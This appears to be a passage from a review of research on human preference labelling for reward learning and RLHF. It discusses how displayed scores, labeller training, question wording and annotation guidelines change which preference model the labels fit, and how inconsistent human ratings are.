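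A mistake in the estimated reward can persist even if only some labellers defer to the screen. Suppose again that two segments differ only in a coin worth 1 point, and that 73 of 100 labellers choose the segment with the coin when they see no display. If the algorithm's early estimate gives coins a slightly negative reward, the screen shows a lower score for that segment. If half of the labellers always pick the higher displayed score and the other half ignore it, only about 37 in 100 will choose the segment with the coin. The reward for the coin that best fits these labels is -0.55, so the screen will again show the coin as a loss, and the next round of labels will come out the same way. With these numbers, fresh labels correct the mistake only if fewer than about a third of labellers defer to the screen.

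An estimate with the right sign would cause a milder problem. The half of labellers who defer would always choose the coin, raising the total to about 87 in 100 and the fitted reward to about 1.9, nearly double the true value. The size of a fitted reward depends on how much labellers disagree, so a display that removes disagreement distorts it.

Estimated regret would be riskier to display than estimated partial return. A wrong reward estimate for a coin or roadblock affects the partial return only of segments that include it. But the same error can change which route looks best, which changes the displayed regret of many segments that don't include that coin or roadblock. To avoid circularity, the numbers shown to labellers would have to come from a source other than the labels.

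Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, showed labellers a number but tried to limit its influence. Their method starts with a rough reward function, such as one that penalises the distance between a robot's hand and an object, and learns a correction from people's preferences. In one test, five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, answering 400 queries in total, 20 after every 10,000 training steps. The interface played two clips side by side with the cumulative reward above each, and the volunteers chose with the arrow keys. The researchers asked them to avoid ties and offered the number only as a reference for pairs they found hard to decide.

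The volunteers did not always follow the number. Cao and colleagues illustrate a kind of comparison in which most labellers preferred the segment with the lower total, and explain that a segment can score well while looking clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often this happened, and they had no group that labelled without the number, since they wanted to compare learning methods rather than displays. The number appears to have come from the simulator's own reward function. If so, this display, like the ones in the delivery game, would not be available on a real task.

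The two studies' results may differ because people follow a displayed number mainly when they accept that it measures what they are supposed to want, although neither study tested this directly. In the delivery game, the researchers had taught people that the score was the goal. The volunteers in the robot study had a description of the task and a short practice round, and they could judge for themselves whether the robot opened a window well. They also knew that the number was only a tiebreaker.

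### The training experiment

Training removes the need for a display, because people learn to estimate the quantity themselves. The curriculum for partial return had seven steps.

1. While people drove the van, the screen showed their "score so far", and the researchers explained how to calculate it.
2. People calculated the score for three segments, with feedback on their answers, and then played more games with the number in view.
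3. They labelled six pairs of segments without any guidance on how to choose.
4. The researchers told them to prefer the path with the higher score so far and took them through a detailed example.
5. They labelled six more pairs. After each one they learned whether their choice was correct and read an explanation, even if they had been right.
6. The researchers told them how not to choose. For example, they should not pick a path because the van looked likely to score more in the future.
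7. They labelled a final six pairs, again with correction.

People then drove around the map used for labelling and compared 50 pairs from it, with no numbers on the screen and no feedback.

The regret curriculum had the same structure but needed more steps to introduce the quantity. People first learned the score so far, then the "biggest possible score increase", which is the value of the cell where the segment ends. Adding the two gives the "biggest possible final score". People calculated the biggest possible increase for three segments, and did the same for the biggest possible final score. In the corridor, segment A has a score so far of -1 and a biggest possible increase of 44, so its biggest possible final score is 43. Segment B has -3 and 48, which gives 45. The two segments in a pair always started in the same cell, so the one with the higher possible final score also had the lower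 regret, and people never had to subtract the value of the start. They learned to choose the segment with the higher possible final score, and not to pick a path just because its score so far was higher.

Both groups practised on the same pairs, which came from other maps. Some pairs had equal partial returns, and the set included pairs on which the two models agreed and pairs on which they disagreed. When the models disagreed, the answer treated as correct in one group was treated as a mistake in the other, so the corrections taught people a rule for comparing segments that did not follow from the game itself.

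The control group also saw the score so far while driving and learned what it meant, but wasn't taught how to choose between paths. At the end, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group answered a question about the biggest possible final score. The experiment tested training and an explicit question together, so it can't show how much either would achieve alone.

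Each group had 10 people. To decide how many labels they needed, the researchers looked in the display experiment's data for the smallest batch in which the steered labels were always at least 100 times more likely under the target model than the control group's labels, and settled on 500 pairs. Each group labelled the same 500, which allowed a more direct comparison than in the display experiment.

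Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that training raised noiseless accuracy from 53.7 to 75.5 per cent for partial return and from 68.8 to 75.4 per cent for regret. Both increases, and the corresponding reductions in loss, were statistically significant. Accuracy rose less for regret because it started higher. People in the control group already tended to choose the segment with less regret, a tendency that training for partial return had to overcome.

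Comparing results between the two experiments is risky because even their control groups, which nobody had steered, differed. The regret model correctly predicted 55.9 per cent of the control group's labels in the display experiment and 68.8 per cent in the training experiment. Between the experiments, the researchers had changed the pairs, the wording of the question, the recruitment website and the numbers that people saw while learning the game. The similar final figures of about 75 per cent therefore don't show that training works as well as a display.

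Regret training may have worked partly by making people more careful or helping them understand the game better. The partial return model predicted the labels of people trained in regret somewhat better than it predicted the control group's, which should not have happened if they had learned only to look ahead. The effect of partial return training seems more specific, because it made labels fit the regret model worse than no training did.

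Practice scores did not help to identify who would follow the rule later. In the regret group, the correlation between each person's conformance on the final six practice pairs and on the 50 real ones was -0.14, which was not significant. In the partial return group, the correlation was undefined because everyone had the same score on the final practice pairs. Ten people and six practice pairs are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result does not support using a short quiz to predict how people will label.

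Training also takes time. The researchers set payments to come to $15 an hour and paid $7.50 for the training experiment, which implies that it took each person about half an hour. A later experiment in which nobody learned a preference model paid $3.75, which implies about a quarter of an hour. The extra time is modest if each person goes on to label thousands of pairs, but in the training experiment each person labelled only 50.

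### The transfer experiment

The training experiment taught people the rule in the same game they later labelled, so the researchers still needed to know that game's rewards to calculate the scores and correct mistakes. Training would be more useful if people could learn the rule in a game with known rewards and then apply it elsewhere.

To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave new subjects the same training in the delivery game, then introduced a game about a spaceship trying to reach Earth. The ship also moves one cell at a time on a grid, but the game looks different and has different rewards. Each move costs 5 points, or 15 in an asteroid field. A gold nugget adds 3 and a piece of space junk subtracts 1. Reaching Earth adds 50, and the bad ending subtracts 100. Everyone learned these rewards before labelling, and the control group learned both games without being taught a rule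 for choosing. Each group again had 10 people.

Partial return training carried over to the new game. Noiseless accuracy was 60.0 per cent for the control group and 86.3 per cent for the trained group. Regret training had no visible effect. Accuracy was 72.9 per cent for the control group and 72.6 per cent for the trained group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. They surveyed subjects afterwards on seven-point scales. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average (1 meant very easy), and the partial return group rated it at 1.2. The regret group rated their own ability to calculate regret at 4.6 on average (7 meant very good), while the partial return group rated their ability to calculate partial return at 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant. They found no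 such differences in the original training experiment, where both kinds of training had worked.

The survey fits the fatigue explanation but doesn't establish it. An average of 2.4 still means people found it fairly easy to focus. The regret group's lower confidence could have come from the difficulty of planning in an unfamiliar game, even if people weren't tired. To calculate the highest possible final score, they must find the best route from the end of each segment and account for the space game's new penalties. For partial return, they only have to replace one set of small numbers with another. A break between the two games, or a second test on a different day, could separate fatigue from difficulty.

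Regret training also had less room to help, because the control group's labels in the space game already fitted regret almost as well as the trained group's labels had in the delivery game. The researchers point this out and add that, as measured by the loss, the control group followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return. Noiseless accuracy gives the opposite ranking, with 72.9 per cent for the control group and 86.3 per cent for those trained in partial return, so this comparison depends on the measure.

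Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that future work could try teaching labellers to judge regret intuitively. People seem to judge decisions quickly and without arithmetic when nobody instructs them, and training might sharpen that ability instead of replacing it with a calculation.

The successful half of the experiment shows that people can carry a rule from one set of explicit rewards to another, but it did not test whether they can apply the rule to rewards that nobody has written down, as practical use would require. The subjects learned exactly how many points everything in the space game was worth, so they could apply the rule by adding up known numbers. A person comparing two attempts to scramble an egg has no such list and would have to apply the idea of a score so far to their own sense of how good or bad each moment was.

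### How developers train labellers for language models

Developers of language models already train labellers, mostly by teaching them what counts as a good response. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to keep people's goals fixed and change how they applied them. The same guidelines can contain both kinds of instruction. Telling labellers to put accuracy ahead of friendliness changes the goal they are supposed to apply, while telling them to consider how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation is closer to steering them toward a preference model.

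Guidelines for labelling text are older than RLHF, and researchers have studied their effect directly. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguished descriptive labelling, which records people's different beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply one belief set out in guidelines. A researcher studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argued that dataset creators should choose one purpose openly, because data collected without a choice serves neither well. They used the terms to describe a dataset's purpose, whereas in the debate over preference models the terms describe how researchers deal with a mismatch between people and an algorithm.

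They tested the difference with 60 people, randomly divided into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and said whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition of hate speech.

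| Group | Average agreement between labellers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines made a large difference to agreement, but asking about criteria and supplying a definition did not. People in the control group also disagreed about mostly the same posts as people in the descriptive group, which suggests that the control group was still applying its own views. Labellers apparently need to know how a standard applies to difficult cases before they can set their own judgement aside.

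Agreement is a weaker test than the conformance measured in the delivery game, because people given the guidelines can answer alike without answering as the people who wrote them would have. Röttger and colleagues also warned that no guidelines cover every case and that biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit. However, written guidelines let outsiders see and dispute the belief a dataset encodes.

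OpenAI followed the prescriptive approach when it trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), its researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When hiring labellers, they compared candidates' rankings with their own and scored the responses candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. They used 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements as a flexible cut-off.

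Unlike training, screening of this kind raises conformance by selecting people who already judge as the developer does, so high agreement afterwards needn't mean that anyone learned anything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded people who misunderstood the game but did not select those who agreed with the target model, so their results are better evidence that people's choices can be changed. That conclusion depends on random assignment, and a developer who trains every labeller has no control group to compare them with.

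Recent projects combine teaching with tests. For *MENLO* (2025), which evaluates how native-like language models' responses are in 47 languages, the researchers distributed written guidelines, then held and recorded live training sessions. Expert labellers then took practice tests on qualities such as tone and fluency, using examples the researchers had already labelled. Anyone who scored below 80 per cent repeated the training. Labellers from an outside company also watched a video walkthrough and passed a quiz on the guidelines before taking the same tests.

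The practice tests used English examples, although the project covered dozens of other languages. Like the transfer experiment, this assumes that people can learn a standard in one setting and apply it in another. The results for partial return and regret suggest that the assumption is safer for some standards than for others. A rule about factual errors may carry over fairly easily, but the right tone in English could be a poor guide to the right tone in another language. A labeller could pass the English tests and still misjudge tone in that language.

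Other projects keep checking labellers' work after the initial test. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of language models' feedback on fiction, labellers read detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had labelled. After every batch, the researchers checked how often each labeller agreed with the others and how long they spent on each story. They graded the work of unusual labellers by hand and replaced about 360 responses from people who failed the checks. Such monitoring can catch fatigue or a gradual return to old habits. Subjects in the training experiment had no help avoiding either once they started on the 50 real pairs.

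Commercial data collection follows a similar pattern on a larger scale. In Lambert's account, the buyer and supplier agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and unusual cases, before labelling starts. They use the first weeks to refine the goals and methods, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of these early batches because of quality problems. The instructions therefore guide the labels but also change in response to them. In the delivery game, the rule was fixed in advance and any departure from it counted as the labeller's mistake.

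Public information about this process is patchy. Meta reported that it tested candidates for work on its Llama 2 model on their understanding of its guidelines and on whether their judgements matched its criteria for quality and sensitive topics. But *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, notes that these tests were for people who wrote example responses, and that Meta did not say whether people who compared responses also took them. The survey found no information on this in Meta's later reports.

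Developers also find it harder than Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did to check whether labellers are following the rule. In the delivery game, a computer can calculate the correct answer for every pair, but two labellers given a long set of guidelines for text can reach the same answer for different reasons, and one of them may have ignored the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that labellers usually don't record which guidelines they relied on, and proposes that they report them with each label. A developer could then see whether a disagreement came from an unclear guideline, conflicting guidelines or a labeller who used none.

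## Changing the question labellers are asked

The easiest way to steer labellers is to change one sentence on the labelling screen. In the question experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the displayed numbers and the lessons on how to choose, and asked each group a different question. They thought this might suit tasks in which partial return is hard to explain, such as comparing the outputs of a language model. Labellers don't need to calculate anything or know that an algorithm will interpret their answers through a preference model. They are also unlikely to notice the steering, since each person sees only one version of the question.

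### Choosing the words

The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a question meant to influence them as little as possible. To steer people toward partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should focus attention on the rewards within the segment. To steer people toward regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In the corridor example, people asked about outcomes should prefer the van that collects two coins while driving away from the goal, while people asked about decision-making should prefer the van that drives straight toward it.

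The researchers wrote the candidate questions. The first author shortlisted three for each target model, and all the authors ranked them by how well they expected each one to guide labellers. In the ranked-choice vote, the winning question for partial return received 60 per cent and the winning question for regret received 80 per cent.

| Target model | Winning question | Rejected questions |
|---|---|---|
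| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" / "Which path looks better, considering only exactly what happened during the path?" |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | "Which path shows better decision-making?" / "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" |

The experts on preference models voted based on what they expected, without first testing the candidate questions on labellers. An expert knows that "immediate outcomes" means a sum of rewards, but a labeller might think it includes where the van ends up.

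One of the rejected questions avoids that ambiguity by having labellers suppose that the task ends after the path. The van's final position would then be worth nothing, so even someone who judges by regret would rank two paths from the same start by their rewards alone. People could keep their usual way of judging and still produce labels that fit partial return. The experiment did not include this question, so it is unknown whether labellers would take the supposition seriously.

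### The question experiment

All three groups learned the game the same way as the control group in the training experiment. Each group then labelled the same pairs, drawn from the 500 used in that experiment.

Each group had nine people. The researchers wanted ten, but they couldn't find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the comprehension test before the pool of available subjects might have changed. Of the 60 people they recruited, they removed 33 for poor comprehension or inattention: 11 of 20 in the control group, 9 of 18 in the partial return group and 13 of 22 in the regret group. Removing so many people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, because those who passed under one question may differ from those who passed under another.

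The question about immediate outcomes made people's labels fit the partial return model better. The model's noiseless accuracy was 54.8 per cent on the control group's labels and 65.2 per cent on the labels of people who answered this question (p = 0.016), and its loss was also significantly lower. The question about decision-making had no detectable effect. The regret model's noiseless accuracy was 69.9 per cent for the control group and 68.7 per cent for the steered group (p = 0.71), and the loss barely changed. The researchers' summary of results marks the change in accuracy as a slight move in the intended direction, but their detailed figures show a slight fall.

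These results are easy to compare with those of the training experiment because the two control groups followed the same procedure, labelled pairs from the same set, and differed in accuracy by only about 1 percentage point on each model. Rewording the question, a change of one sentence, raised accuracy for partial return by 10 points, nearly half the 22-point gain from training that included practice and corrections.

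However, each group had only nine people, each supplying about a ninth of the labels, so a few individuals could make a large difference. If one person's agreement with partial return rose from 50 to 100 per cent, the group's accuracy would rise by more than 5 points, and two such people could account for the whole effect. The significance test for accuracy also probably overstates how certain the result is, because it counted every label separately, although labels from the same person are likely to be similar.

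The reworded question seems to have made people give more weight to the rewards within a segment while they continued to look ahead. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues plotted the labels, they saw that the change in state value still influenced choices in all three groups, including the one asked about immediate outcomes. Displaying the score or training people to use it had greatly weakened that influence.

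Some of the effect may not depend on the words "immediate outcomes". Judged by its loss, the partial return model also predicted the labels of people asked about decision-making better than the control group's, and nearly as well as those of people asked about immediate outcomes, the group it was meant to suit. Perhaps any specific question makes people look at the paths more carefully than a general question about what they prefer. Comparing the two specific questions with each other is therefore a stricter test of wording than comparing either with the control, and the difference in loss between them was small.

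### Why the regret question may have failed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, as they did for the failed regret training in the space game, that unsteered labels already fit regret fairly well. The control group's labels matched regret more often than the labels of the group steered toward partial return matched partial return. If people asked which path they prefer already consider whether the van is being driven well, asking them about decision-making instead would change little.

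This can't be the whole explanation, because training in regret raised accuracy to 75.4 per cent from nearly the same starting point. There was room for an improvement of about 5 points, and the question produced none. The experiment was also too small to show that the question has no effect, since the results would be compatible with a true gain of about 5 points even if every label were independent.

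Another possible explanation is that a question can change what people try to judge but not how well they judge it. Regret is harder to work out than partial return, and the training taught people how to work it out, but the question didn't. If so, rewording should work best when the target model requires a judgement that people can already make but don't usually think to make. The results fit this explanation, but one success and one failure aren't enough to establish it.

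The control group's labels also show that an apparently neutral question can favour one preference model over another. At least in this game, answers to "Which path do you prefer?" fit an algorithm that assumes regret better than one that assumes partial return, so a developer whose algorithm assumes partial return has more reason to reword the question.

### The tunnel experiment

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate regret from change in expected return, using a map with tunnels. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one, chosen at random, at no extra cost. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the destination is far away, because the van may come out much closer, but a bad one when the destination is already near.

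Suppose the van is three cells from the destination and every move subtracts 1 point, including the last, so its current cell is worth 47. A tunnel beside it has two equally likely exits. One is next to the destination, in a cell worth 49, and the other is in a cell with a sheep, where the van loses 50 points and the game ends. The van enters and comes out beside the destination. Its change in expected return is -1 + 49 - 47 = 1, compared with 0 for driving one cell toward the destination, so a labeller who follows change in expected return will tend to prefer the lucky van. But entering the tunnel was worth only -1.5 on average, so the decision has a regret of 48.5, and a labeller who follows regret will almost always prefer the van that stayed on the road. The two models can differ in this way only on segments that pass through a tunnel.

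The researchers again asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They asked a third group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant this question to make people consider both the rewards along the path and where the van ends up, and so judge paths by change in expected return. Each group had ten people.

Neither question significantly affected conformance with its target. For change in expected return, noiseless accuracy was 67.8 per cent in the control group and 69.4 per cent in the steered group. For regret, accuracy was lower in the steered group (61.2 per cent, against 65.9 per cent in the control group), but the loss was slightly better. The decision-making question has now failed to raise accuracy in both versions of the game. In the first version, this may be partly because the labels already fitted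 regret unusually well, but that explanation does not apply to the second.

The question about where to start did change the labels, but it moved them toward the regret model, which it was not designed to do. The regret model predicted this group's labels significantly better than the control group's, as measured by the loss (p < 0.05 in the study's main text, p < 0.01 in an appendix). It even fitted them slightly better than the labels of people who had been asked about decision-making.

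The wording may explain the shift. Someone choosing a path "to start with" may imagine standing at the beginning, before knowing where the tunnel will lead. From there, they would consider what could happen and give little weight to luck, which is how regret treats a decision. The researchers did not ask people how they understood the question, so this remains a guess. They also hadn't predicted the shift, and it was one of several comparisons, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone uses this question to steer people toward regret.

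If the researchers had compared the labels only with change in expected return, they would have concluded that the question did almost nothing. A developer testing a new wording should therefore check the labels against every preference model under consideration. A question that doesn't work for the intended model may still suit an algorithm that assumes a different one, and even a question that works may produce labels that fit another model better. These checks require a task with known rewards, so the developer would have to assume that the wording works the same way on the real task, and the tunnel experiment gives little reason to be confident of that.

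### Asking for facts and asking for verdicts

Much larger experiments on other labelling tasks show that two questions can produce different labels even when they seem logically equivalent. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) studied systems that decide whether something breaks a rule. A developer might ask people whether certain features are present and have a computer apply the rule to their answers, or ask people directly whether the rule is broken.

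The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals. For every rule, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to label them. Twenty people judged each item under each condition.

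One group did not see the rule and said whether each of the three features was present. If a person marked any feature as present, the researchers counted that as a judgement that the item broke the rule. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then selected the features that justified their answer.

People found fewer violations when asked for a verdict than when asked about features. The share of people whose answers implied a violation was lower by an average of 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for all four rules. When items were tested individually, it was significant for between 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals. Among meals that people found hard to agree on, it was significant for 63.3 per cent.

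The way answers were combined could explain part of the gap. A person asked about three features has three chances to make a mistake that counts as a violation. If someone wrongly marks each absent feature as present 5 per cent of the time, an item with none of the three will appear to break the rule 14 per cent of the time. But the people giving verdicts were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 features as present. This suggests that the question affected how they saw the items, although they marked features to justify a verdict they had already given.

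Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether verdicts differed from answers to the feature questions because people asked for verdicts knew more about the purpose of the task. They gave another group the feature questions with added context, such as that the features would help decide whether clothes could be worn in an office or school. This group's answers still differed significantly from the verdicts. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the answers.

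The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they enforce a rule. Wrongly ruling that a dog breaks the rule could harm its owner, so people may demand more evidence before declaring a violation than before describing the dog as large. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the harm a verdict could do.

Other changes of wording had no such effect. On a sample of the items, the researchers found no significant difference between asking whether something complied with the rule and asking whether it violated the rule. The labels differed according to whether people had to reach a verdict. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hateful posts, a new question also changed little without detailed guidelines. The larger differences therefore don't show that labels depend on every detail of phrasing.

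Balagopalan and colleagues also trained models to predict the verdicts. Those trained on the feature answers were less accurate than those trained on verdicts, and they wrongly predicted violations more often. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding 20 to 40 per cent random noise to the labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data. Collecting more feature answers would not necessarily have solved this, because the errors tended to go in one direction.

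Like a preference model, the computer's rule for turning features into verdicts is the developer's assumption about how one kind of judgement leads to another. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers ask people for the judgement the system will have to make and disclose the questions they used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose a question to suit the algorithm's assumptions. The two recommendations can conflict. A question about immediate outcomes may produce labels that an algorithm can interpret correctly, but those labels don't record which path people would choose overall. They are useful only if the algorithm treats them as evidence about rewards and then computes which behaviour is best.

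### How labellers interpret broad criteria

Developers of language models often ask labellers broad questions, such as which response is better, more helpful or safer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One response lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour, another tells the user to see a doctor, and a third offers reassurance. Labellers have to decide for themselves whether to put accuracy, expert help or the user's peace of mind first, so they could choose different responses.

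Buyl and colleagues examined labels in two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF concerned with avoiding harm. For the latter, Anthropic had largely let labellers use their own intuitions about what "harmful" meant. The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair followed each principle better, or whether neither did. They then compared GPT-4o's decisions with the labellers' choices.

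In roughly 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses, so labellers had to prioritise one. In these cases, the HH-RLHF labellers most often followed principles such as rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism. They gave low priority to being helpful and to protecting free speech. No principle took priority in every conflict, so the labellers were not applying a simple ranking.

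Labellers also often chose the response that the principles opposed. When at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other, labellers still chose the unfavoured response 28.9 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so for 14.4 per cent of general preference labels, 20.0 per cent of helpfulness labels and 14.0 per cent of safety labels.

Buyl and colleagues overstate the case when they call such choices arbitrary. Under their definition, a single principle can form a consensus if the other 20 are indifferent, and a labeller may have had a good reason that was not on the list. The figures also depend on GPT-4o's reading of the principles. Because GPT-4o supplied the judgements, its own choices predictably went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, did so 9.3 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF.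 Some of the labellers' disagreement with the consensus is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o about what the principles mean.

PKU-SafeRLHF comes closest to a comparison of questions, with separate labels for which response is better in general, which is more helpful and which is safer. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each set of labels agreed with them. The helpfulness ranking reversed 25.6 per cent of pairs of principles relative to the general ranking, and the safety ranking reversed 32.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that labellers gave priority to helpfulness when stating a general preference. Given the margins of error, the difference between these figures could be due to chance, and nobody randomly assigned labellers to different questions. Still, both rankings differ considerably from the general one, so a developer can't assume that a broad question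 will produce the same priorities as a narrower one.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes labelling as a process of interpretation in which the labeller has to understand what the user wants, decide which principles apply and settle any conflict between them before choosing a response. Rewording the question could influence any of these steps, and the effect is hard to interpret without known rewards like those in the delivery game. When a developer replaces "better" with "safer", labellers may apply the same values differently or conclude that the developer wants them to serve a different goal, and the developer can't tell which from the labels alone.

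The wording of the material that people judge can also affect their ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. The mean ratings within a pair differed by an average of 17.7 points, although only one of the two differences was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Two pairs are too few to show how common such shifts are. Still, a developer who tests a new question should keep the material the same, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did by giving every group the same paths.

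## How order, format and context shift labels unintentionally

Experiments on steering compare a redesigned interface with an ordinary one, but the ordinary interface influences answers too. Its designers have to decide which option goes on the left, whether labellers may decline to answer, and what to tell them about the purpose of the task. Even when none of this changes, people may label the same item differently a second time. Researchers who don't allow for this variation can mistake it for an effect of the interface.

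### When people rate the same thing twice

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets, which offer far more evidence than their 15-person survey of reworded prompts. They argue that developers put great effort into combining people's labels without first checking whether the labels reflect preferences at all.

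They divide labels into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as a labeller misreading the task. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, even if they haven't fully made up their mind.

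Ghafouri and colleagues would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, because they contain no information about values. Artifacts need a clearer task or better screening. Constructed preferences are harder to deal with. If someone picks one response in 75 per cent of contexts, an algorithm can reasonably learn from this as a weak preference, unless the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which response came first.

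A single label isn't enough to tell which kind it is, so the researchers propose four tests. Temporal consistency means giving the same item the same label later. Framing consistency means giving the same label when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Order consistency means choosing the same response regardless of which comes first. Cross-item consistency means taking similar positions on different items that involve the same value.

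Labellers can pass all of these tests and still interpret the same question differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be consistent. Their disagreement will look like a difference in values, even though they are answering different questions.

The researchers applied the temporal test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. They looked for cases in which a person had scored the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them by hand.

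| Kind of label | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A chatbot stays neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A chatbot repeats the user's question word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

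The researchers could not see what people were thinking, so they sorted the cases by what each exchange was about. They counted a large swing in the scores for a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. So, unsurprisingly, all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category. The researchers also started with inconsistent scores, so the table describes unstable labels but doesn't show how common they are.

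Their broader estimate for PRISM is less convincing. They report that the typical person gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56 per cent of the pairs with similar prompts. But similar prompts can have different responses, and it is not inconsistent to score a good response above a bad one. Of 136 PRISM pairs that the researchers counted as inconsistent, only 65 contained the same response.

The framing test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

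| What both prompts asked about | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average ratings of the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app by reverse-engineering it | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

On the app prompts, many people changed their ratings a great deal, but in both directions, so the averages barely differed and a developer who collected enough ratings would hardly notice. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, and collecting more ratings would not correct that. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor prompts arguably aren't. One is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about how to maximise power output while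 suppressing automatic shutdown.

Both datasets contain scores for single items, while most RLHF uses comparisons. If a labeller is in a generous mood and scores both responses 20 points higher than usual, their preference between the two stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering the survey questions their argument draws on. They also concede that when one response is clearly better, labels probably rest on stable preferences. They are mainly concerned with ambiguous or contested judgements, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

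### What removing inconsistent labellers changes

The best-known result from the PluriHarms analysis concerns what would happen if developers left out the least consistent people. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers needed another measure. They sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of their ratings in a random set of the same size}}$$

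A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most people's average ratio was below 1, so their ratings followed the themes to some extent.

In the analysis, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.2 points. The abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering causes. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing one half would move the overall average by only 6.6 points.

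The researchers also simulated a small labelling project. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five people and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the majority judgement on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The published headline figure is that filtering reverses the judgement on 18.6 per cent of prompts, which matches the two counts combined (28 out of about 150). If the figure was calculated that way, removing the less consistent half reversed the judgement on only about 11 per cent of prompts.

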